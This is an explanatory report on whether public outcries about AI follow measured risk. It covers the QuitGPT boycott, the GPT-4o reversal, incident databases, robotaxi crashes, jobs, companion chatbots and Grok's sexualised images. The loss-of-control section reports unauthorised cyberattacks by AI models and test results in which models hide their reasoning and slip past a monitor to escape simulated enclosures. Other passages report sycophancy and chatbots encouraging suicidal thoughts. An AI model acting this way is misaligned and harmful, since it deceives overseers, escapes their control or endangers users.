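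OpenAI's new wording bans "deliberate" tracking, so lawyers could still argue about data on Americans that the military gathers by accident. The Intercept (2026) thought the company's muddled messages that week raised more doubts about how far it would go along with the government. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards mostly "safety theater". Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that he later apologised for the memo's tone and called it out of date.

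### How many people left ChatGPT

Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how people use apps, produced the percentages that made headlines. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The average daily change over the previous month had been 9%. One-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose 775%. Claude rose to first place in the US App Store, from 124th a month earlier.

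A rise of 295% means that almost four times as many people deleted the ChatGPT app that Saturday as on the day before, but Sensor Tower did not publish the number of people. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. On 2 March, ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews, or about one for every 180,000 of its roughly 900 million weekly users worldwide.

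Other measures moved much less. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13% on the Saturday but were soon only 2% below their level a week earlier. Much of the fall was therefore probably the usual weekend dip. Claude's growth also looks larger in percentages because it started small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's.

QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, published its own much larger numbers. It claimed 1.5 million participants by 2 March, but *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* (Farrant, 2026) noted that this included people who had only shared boycott messages. The claim soon rose to 2.5 million. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* quotes the campaign as saying it estimated that figure from website signatures, social media share counts and app usage data. Someone who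 signed, shared a post and deleted the app could have been counted three times. Even if all 2.5 million were separate people who had left for good, they would have been 0.28% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Caswell reported that the campaign claimed four million participants by June. In an interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers put the number at 4.5 million and estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. By these figures, about one participant in 22 cancelled, though many of the others probably had only free accounts. The cancellations amounted to about 0.4% of OpenAI's roughly 50 million paying subscribers.

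*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) estimates that OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month if ten million people left ChatGPT and one in twenty of them had been paying. Over a year, that is around 0.4% of the $30 billion OpenAI hoped to earn in 2026.

#### Whether they stayed away

*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) summarises later Sensor Tower data showing that the boycott outlasted the news coverage. US uninstalls peaked at about three times their usual level in the week of 9–15 March, although OpenAI had amended its contract on 2 March. People may not have heard of the change, may not have thought it enough, or may have been following friends who had already left.

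Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, though ChatGPT's lead has been smaller since then than it was before. ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users in May. According to the software vendor Airefs, ChatGPT had one billion weekly users by the end of July, up from 900 million in February.

Many boycotters could have stayed away despite those totals, because new users could have outnumbered them. Claude's share of the US market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May, and Huang thinks that many people who deleted ChatGPT switched to it. But ChatGPT's share of US mobile use had already fallen before the boycott, from 69% in January 2025 to 45% in January 2026 by Alberto's figures. Nolan (2026) described the decline in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* three weeks before the Pentagon deal. Nobody seems to have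 tracked how many of the people who deleted the app in March came back.

### What officials could learn from the boycott

Lohmann's method starts with the people who would have protested anyway, and QuitGPT's early pledges give a rough baseline for them. The boycott began in January, and TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that before the Pentagon deal, more than 17,000 people had pledged to cancel. They objected to a donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* puts the donation at $25 million, to a political fund that supports Trump. The later claim of 2.5 million counts many more kinds of action than pledges, so the two figures are not comparable, but the jump in uninstalls shows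 that the deal brought in many new people.

In Lohmann's model, turnout is informative because each activist moderate knows something the leader does not. An Instagram user could see that Meta had opted her in to Muse Image, but a ChatGPT user had no special knowledge of a contract for classified work and had read much the same news as any official. The uninstalls are therefore good evidence that many people minded their chatbot's maker working with the military on these terms, but hardly evidence of whether the terms would have allowed surveillance.

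OpenAI's amendment suggests that the contract had a weakness. The new wording covered purchased personal data, the gap that Amodei had described two days before the boycott took off. An official could have found this gap without data on app deletions by comparing his statement with the contract language that OpenAI published.

The size of the boycott was also not a measure of how serious the weakness was, because the number of people who leave depends on how easy it is to leave and on what else is in the news. The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter, argued that boycotts work when they are narrow and easy, with good alternatives. Such boycotts attract more people, but joining one is weaker evidence of strong feeling. The United States also began military strikes on Iran on the same Saturday, so some people may have been reacting to the war.

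#### Who took part

An online post urging people to cancel ChatGPT had received 30,000 upvotes, but only about three dozen people came to the protest at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. They gave Platformer's reporter a range of reasons for coming. Some feared surveillance or weapons that kill without a human decision. Others talked about data centres' use of water and electricity, or about billionaires. A software engineer was angry that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract, and a computer scientist warned that AI would kill everybody. Some knew details of the contract, while others had seen only a headline or two. Several had no ChatGPT account to cancel because they already used Claude.

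An official would have been wrong to assume that all the protesters objected to the surveillance terms, or to dismiss them as people who hate AI, since most said they used it regularly. Their mixed motives make it hard to discount the turnout in Lohmann's way. Someone who came because of data centres was a committed opponent on the issue of the contract, but might have been an activist moderate in a dispute about electricity prices.

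#### Rivals and other suppliers

Anthropic gained from the boycott, though its rise had started earlier. Claude had already climbed the rankings after Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Airefs thinks the boycott probably explains little of Anthropic's revenue growth, because that growth came mainly from businesses that build its models into their own software.

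A complaint can be valid even if a rival gains from it, but people who switch may just prefer the other product, and the rival has a reason to publicise the complaint. Not everyone switched to a company that had refused the Pentagon. One protester told Platformer that the week's events had led her to switch from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, and US downloads of Gemini rose 9% as the news broke. Google and Elon Musk's company xAI also had Pentagon contracts.

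Blame therefore fell mainly on one company, though several parties contributed to the problem. The Pentagon had set the terms. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies robotics, gave half the blame to Anthropic for years of hype about what its models could do, and half to the Pentagon for firing people who would have advised it against foolish uses.

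Similar agreements followed without a comparable boycott. Google signed a deal for classified work in late April while some of its researchers protested, and Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) found many of the deal's terms unclear. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Michael said the Pentagon had learned from its dispute with Anthropic that relying on one supplier was irresponsible. On 1 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that staff could now use ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, through the military's platform.

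The boycott probably helped to change one contract, though Altman was also facing questions from his own staff. OpenAI amended the contract within three days, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed. The amendment did not bind the other seven companies, and a boycott could hardly have put pressure on some of them, such as Oracle, which has no popular chatbot for people to delete. An official who wanted a surveillance ban to cover every supplier would have had to write it into law or into the Pentagon's standard terms. The amendment also did not address the donation that had started QuitGPT, so the campaign had no reason to stop.

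### The protest over GPT-4o

Six months earlier, ChatGPT's users had forced a faster reversal for a different reason. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users liked GPT-4o's warm manner. Some described its removal as losing a friend, and others had built their work around it. Many complained on Reddit and X, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. By the next day Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days.

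These protesters knew how much they relied on the model, which OpenAI did not know. In that respect the outcry was better evidence of a problem than the Pentagon boycott, because each complaint was a first-hand report. It was also clear who was responsible, since OpenAI had made the decision alone.

The outcry over GPT-4o was a poor guide to how many people were affected, because the most attached users had the most reason to post. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying customers could select it, so that figure understates its popularity among people who had the choice, but most ChatGPT users had evidently moved to other models.

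Whether restoring the model was the right remedy depends on whether users' attachment to it was good for them, and the protesters were badly placed to judge that. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Some of the families who later sued OpenAI over relatives' deaths blamed GPT-4o in particular. QuitGPT cited the distress at its removal as an example of the emotional dependence that ChatGPT creates. The same posts could therefore support a demand to keep the model or to restrict it, and people who hadn't noticed that the model had harmed them would not have been among those complaining.

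OpenAI could also grant this demand easily, by switching an old model back on, whereas changing the Pentagon contract required the Pentagon's consent. The speed of the reversal is therefore weak evidence that the users were right. Part of their complaint, that they had lost GPT-4o overnight, did not depend on whether the model was good for them. When OpenAI finally retired it, users got about two weeks' notice.

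## Whether public concern follows measured risk

To judge whether a public reaction responds to a real danger, officials need a measure of the danger that is independent of the reaction. The people who complained about losing GPT-4o, for example, knew how much they missed it but not whether it had been bad for them. Officials can consult databases of AI incidents, experts or forecasts, but each is harder to use than it looks.

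### Incident databases and the press

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms involving AI, compiled by volunteers and editors mostly from news stories. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. An official who sees either count rise during an outcry can't be sure the outcry has a real cause, because outcries also send reporters looking for AI failures, and their stories add to the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, describes how the count can also fall behind the harm, since individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

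News stories can also be collected and then reported as research findings. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". A reader might think that the newspaper and the study had reached the same conclusion independently, although the database consists largely of news stories.

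The number of reports filed under an incident is no better a measure of public attention because, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one prolific volunteer often submits most of them. One such volunteer told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time.

Incident databases also affect which companies seem to be at fault. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, which owns Google. OpenAI's products may be more dangerous than others, but they also have more users and get more press than most.

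Harms that build up slowly are the most likely to be missing from incident databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that these databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that don't involve one rarely appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence on a chatbot as an example. None of its records contains a child's own account, because a journalist, lawyer, regulator or platform reported every case.

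Companies' own reports avoid the bias of press coverage but have a different one. A company that spends more on finding misuse will find more of it, so the most careful company can look the most dangerous.

#### What a rising count can mean

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that can push a count up. Their argument amounts to a simple product:

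reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get reported

They tried to separate these for American users who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a response as harmful if the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
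| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share of these conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

By these estimates, people alarmed that chatbots were doing more harm in 2025 were right, though a company could also have been right that its chatbot was safer per conversation. The number of news entries grew almost tenfold, more than the estimated harm did.

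The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figures for how often users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly, and assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. That could hide worse results on companion apps, which are popular with teenagers. Allowing for such errors, they estimated about a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use grew, and about a 10% chance that both rose. In the remaining cases, the direction was unclear from the data.

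#### A check against official records

Robotaxis are a rare case in which press reports can be compared with a fuller record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their cars' mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with collisions reported to the state from January 2019 to February 2025.

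The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rose and fell in perfect step. Allowing for a two-month delay in reporting raised it to 0.20, which chance could still explain. The researchers also used each series separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases matched in about 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

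The correlation could be low even if reporters faithfully covered only the worst crashes, because the state also counts minor bumps and the comparison gave them equal weight. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that the press ignores danger, but it does mean that an official can't use the number of press reports to tell whether collisions are becoming more common.

### Why experts and the public disagree

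An official could instead ask whether experts share the public's worry. In 2025 the Pew Research Center published the answers of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts to many of the same questions. Pew found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. It also found that 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of the experts.

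Experts know more about AI than the public, but the experts Pew surveyed had written for or spoken at AI conferences, and many of them make their living from the technology. Someone who builds AI systems may correctly judge what they can do and still misjudge how a call-centre worker will fare. Researchers who specialise in AI's dangers also have a financial interest, since concern about those dangers funds their work.

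Ignorance does not explain the public's worry either. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 50% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and some of the first group may have overestimated it. Still, a campaign to inform the public might not reduce its concern.

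#### What people count as risk

Experts and the public may mean different things by "risk". *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed experiments in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th.

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when researchers asked, but they also gave a higher rank to hazards that they dreaded and felt unable to control, that could kill many people at once, or that put some people in danger for the benefit of others. They were also warier of hazards that were new or hard to observe.

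Slovic argued that an accident matters for what people think it reveals as well as for the harm it does. A train crash that kills many people may cause little upheaval because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause a great deal of upheaval if people take it as a sign that the operators do not understand the system.

Officials have a reason not to dismiss every gap between public alarm and the death toll as a mistake. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a company's experiment, and may reasonably want it to be safer than a car driven by a neighbour. But the belief that robotaxis injure people more often than human drivers do is a factual claim, which crash data can test however unfair the arrangement is.

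Quinnipiac's poll suggests that people value control as well as accuracy. Quinnipiac asked respondents which they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, and 81% wanted a human and the AI together. But some may have doubted the premise, or thought that two readers would catch more than one would.

### Robotaxis

#### What Cruise left out

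On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The driverless car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it started to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning Cruise employees told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, about the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent the full video the same day but did not correct the account in its next report, ten days after the crash.

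Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated the incident for Cruise, found that the company's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting early coverage that suggested the Cruise car had caused the accident. That coverage was unfair, since a human driver had hit the woman first. But in trying to correct it, the leaders told officials about the other driver and left out what their own car did next.

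California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that nobody at Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cruise's later agreement to avoid prosecution, in which it took responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to obstruct the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

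The crash was weak evidence that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers do. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers on comparable San Francisco streets have 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the more than five million miles Cruise had driven. Nobody outside Cruise could work out its crash rate. Carrier Management (2026) reported that when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, studied robotaxi crashes, only Waymo's mileage was available.

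The dragging was better evidence because it exposed a fault that every car with the same software could repeat. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. The omission was even more informative about the company, because regulators relied on Cruise for most of what they knew about its cars, and one misleading report gave them reason to doubt all the others.

#### Waymo's record and the freeway bar

The case for Waymo's safety is strong. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a difference the company reports as 82% fewer injury crashes. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

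The human figure includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage about 74%, so the adjustment accounts for much less of the gap than the driving does.

Independent evidence also suggests that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported 81% fewer injury crashes and an overall advantage that ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

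The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described two caveats to the robotaxi safety results. First, robotaxis often drive empty, so a collision has fewer people to injure. This cannot explain the results for people outside the car, though. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Second, the IIHS study did not cover freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's own comparison also uses a benchmark for surface streets.

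On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, set the state's phrase "imminent hazard to public safety" beside the company's crash figures. The two do not conflict, because the figures describe city streets and the order applied only to freeways.

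Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit, but this is only slightly reassuring. Even if each drive into a work zone had a 60% chance of injuring someone, three in a row would still pass without injury about 6% of the time. The state had a better reason to act than any single event, because Waymo's cars had entered construction zones again after the company took corrective action over similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

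Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions that a clip of the car at the police traffic break had gone viral before the order. The clip may have added to the pressure, but the reasons the state gave would have been just as good without it.

#### Crash risk or candour?

Public anger at Waymo in San Francisco did not follow crash rates alone. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports protests there after Waymo's cars killed animals. A city supervisor, Jackie Fielder, urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars could operate in their communities. Waymo's safety figures do not include animals. Human drivers also kill pets, but nobody in the dispute seems to have compared their record with Waymo's.

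A company's candour about crashes cannot fully explain the public reaction either, because Waymo publishes its crash data and still met protests. Nobody seems to have polled San Franciscans in the weeks after the Cruise crash, so we cannot tell how much of the anger was about the injury and how much was about Cruise's omission. In both cases, though, regulators acted on things that crash rates do not measure. Cruise lost its driverless permits after misleading them, while Waymo kept its city service and lost access only to the roads where its cars had repeatedly made errors.

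Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that people expect robots to do better than humans, and that robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. He also warned that Waymo's software changes constantly, so its past safety record is an imperfect guide to the cars now on the road. An official should treat the first point as a fact about what the public will accept and the second as bearing on how safe the cars are.

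### Jobs

By March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The evidence on how AI has affected jobs so far is mixed.

In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Head Topics, 2026).

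The three results conflict less than they seem to. The American and French studies both found a problem among young people but no general collapse. The Canadian result is a warning that other causes, such as a general slowdown in hiring, can reduce young people's chances at the same time, so a fall in jobs exposed to AI is not enough evidence to blame AI.

Public worry follows the same pattern by age. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57% of the oldest. Young people may be reporting what they see when they apply for work, or they may just read more about AI; the poll does not show which. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally pessimistic, at 71% and 73%, although language models mostly affect office work. That looks more like a general mood than a response to conditions in each kind of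 job.

Studies of past hiring cannot refute a forecast of fewer jobs, because the forecast is about the future. It is also consistent that 70% expected fewer jobs while 30% of workers feared for their own. If AI removed one job in ten, the 70% would be right, and nine workers in ten would keep their jobs.

The same gap appears for AI in general. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 49% of Americans thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought so for themselves. People know their own lives first-hand, but for society they must rely on news and what others say. An official who wants to know whether AI is already hurting workers should therefore give more weight to a rise in people's concern for themselves. Workers' fear for their own jobs rose nine points, less than the 14-point rise in the general forecast,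 but it is probably the more informative change.

### Loss of human control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer stop or correct them. Public worry about this was high by autumn 2026, after Amodei's essay and the unauthorised cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. Some experts also became more concerned in the following weeks.

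The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts cover AI's abilities, not the likelihood of a catastrophe, but if they are right, there would be less time to solve the problem of control.

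Official test results moved in the same direction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning that supervisors read to check on them. When the institute's researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, newer models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. This is evidence of what the models can do, but not of what they would try unprompted.

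Public alarm came two or three months before the experts' revisions, but that does not mean the public saw something experts had missed. The September alarm began with insiders, and most people had no other way to learn what the newest models could do. Agreement between the public and the experts is therefore closer to one source of evidence than two.

#### Why nobody can score the forecasts

Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions and checking the results. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect:

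Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for questions such as whether it will rain tomorrow, but not for human extinction from AI. People with good forecasting records put that risk at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. If extinction does not happen, the first forecast scores about 0.00001 and the second 0.0009, both close to the perfect score of 0. To tell a 3% risk from a much smaller one, researchers would need something like 100 comparable risks, and even 100 risks of 3% would all pass without disaster about 5% of the time. There is only one such risk, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

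A record of good forecasts on other subjects helps only if the skill carries over to AI. The experts who gave the 3% know more about AI but have less of a forecasting record. Near-term forecasts are more useful because anyone will be able to check by the start of 2028 whether the AI Futures Project was right about 2027. If it was, its methods will deserve more trust, though that would not show that it can judge the chance of losing control of AI.

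For this risk, an official can check only whether public concern moved in the same direction as expert concern, and in autumn 2026 it did. An official can't check whether the public is too worried, because nobody has a tested way to estimate how likely the harm is.

### The data a proper test would need

No study seems to have tested whether news coverage of AI, or public concern about it, rises and falls with the severity of AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues come closest, but they count incidents without grading their severity and include no opinion polls. Their work on deepfakes shows why attention has to be measured separately. The raw number of deepfake incidents jumped in 2023, but after they adjusted for Google searches and the popularity of deepfake software, the jump appeared about a year earlier, in March 2022.

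A proper test would start with a list of failures compiled without regard to publicity and graded by assessors who had not seen the coverage. Researchers would also need the amount of use (such as miles driven or conversations held), the volume of news, and answers to a poll question whose wording stays the same, all for the same months and the same type of AI.

Researchers could compare months that had similar amounts of news coverage but incidents of different severity. If concern rose more after the months with more severe incidents, the public would be responding to something besides the amount of coverage.

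Researchers would need about 85 months of data, or seven years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between public concern and measured risk. Comparing many cities at once could shorten this, but national news reaches all of them, so ten cities would provide much less than ten times the evidence.

For most kinds of AI, incident records do not exist or are not public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law on the most advanced models covers only the most serious events and does not require publication either.

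Robotaxis are the best place to start testing whether public concern follows measured risk. NHTSA already collects reports of their crashes, including the severity of any injuries, and Waymo publishes its mileage by city. A regular local poll is still needed. Researchers would also have to check the companies' reports against police records and video, because Cruise's report recorded its October 2023 crash in San Francisco but omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

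## How governments and companies responded to public anger over AI

Officials seldom have years to gather data before they must respond to an outcry. Since 2024 they have faced anger over the deaths of teenagers, sexual images of real people, the building of data centres, and AI models that broke into other organisations' computers. Each outcry was about a real problem, but the remedies did not always apply to whoever could have prevented the harm.

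### Companion chatbots and teenage suicides

Companion chatbots play the role of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service where users create characters and talk to them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had become his confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family.

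People expressed their anger mostly through courts and hearings. More families sued, and in September 2025 several parents testified to a Senate committee.

Within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children (Claims Journal, 2025). The companies included Google, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders, according to the FTC. They used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. By then OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had announced parental controls and other safety features for teenagers (Axios, *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, 2025).

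Character.AI went furthest, deciding to end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would check ages. A 15-year-old who passes for an adult gets the adult service, without the limits that Character.AI used to place on teenagers' accounts. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that teenagers who lost an AI companion too abruptly might be at greater risk of harming themselves.

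California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies that run these chatbots must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also tell users they know are minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying it could end up banning minors from using these products.

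#### What researchers know about the harm

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in 2025 in which 981 adults used ChatGPT. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. In a Stanford survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, however, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. In a RAND study, researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots handled the safest and the most dangerous questions much as clinicians would, but were inconsistent on those in between.

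None of this shows whether companion chatbots increase teenage suicides. About 10 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. If heavy use raised that rate by a fifth, researchers would have to follow more than four million heavy users and as many non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for the possibility that unhappy teenagers seek out companion chatbots.

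A regulator can still identify a fault without that study. If a chatbot's records show that it continued a romantic role-play with a child who was talking about suicide, anyone can judge whether it should have. SB 243 addresses that fault but does not settle how many deaths chatbots have caused.

Blame matched responsibility better here than in most cases, because it fell on companies that had designed the product and had the records. Garcia sued both Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with several families, so no court decided how to divide responsibility between them. OpenAI still faces claims. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for allegedly misleading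 users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

Character.AI's ban covers only its own app, so a teenager can quickly switch to another companion app. California's law covers every operator in the state, but whether it applies to a general chatbot like ChatGPT may depend on how courts interpret its definition, which is based on whether a system can meet a user's "social needs".

### Grok's sexualised images

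In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X began letting users alter photographs by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot. People soon discovered that Grok would edit a picture to undress anyone in it. Users could request this publicly under the original post, and the altered image appeared where the person's friends and colleagues could see it.

Women who found themselves in such pictures complained on X, and newspapers and child protection groups took up the complaints within days. Musk at first laughed at the images and praised X's user growth, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

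Unusually, outside researchers measured the problem while the anger was still rising. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over eleven days. It judged that 101 of the sampled images showed children in a sexualised way.

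estimated total = 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 images

Allowing for sampling error, the total lies between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Even a tenth of that number would have justified alarm, but "at least" is slightly too strong, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and the campaigners counted images of children in swimwear, some of which would not meet a legal definition.

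#### Regulators and the product change

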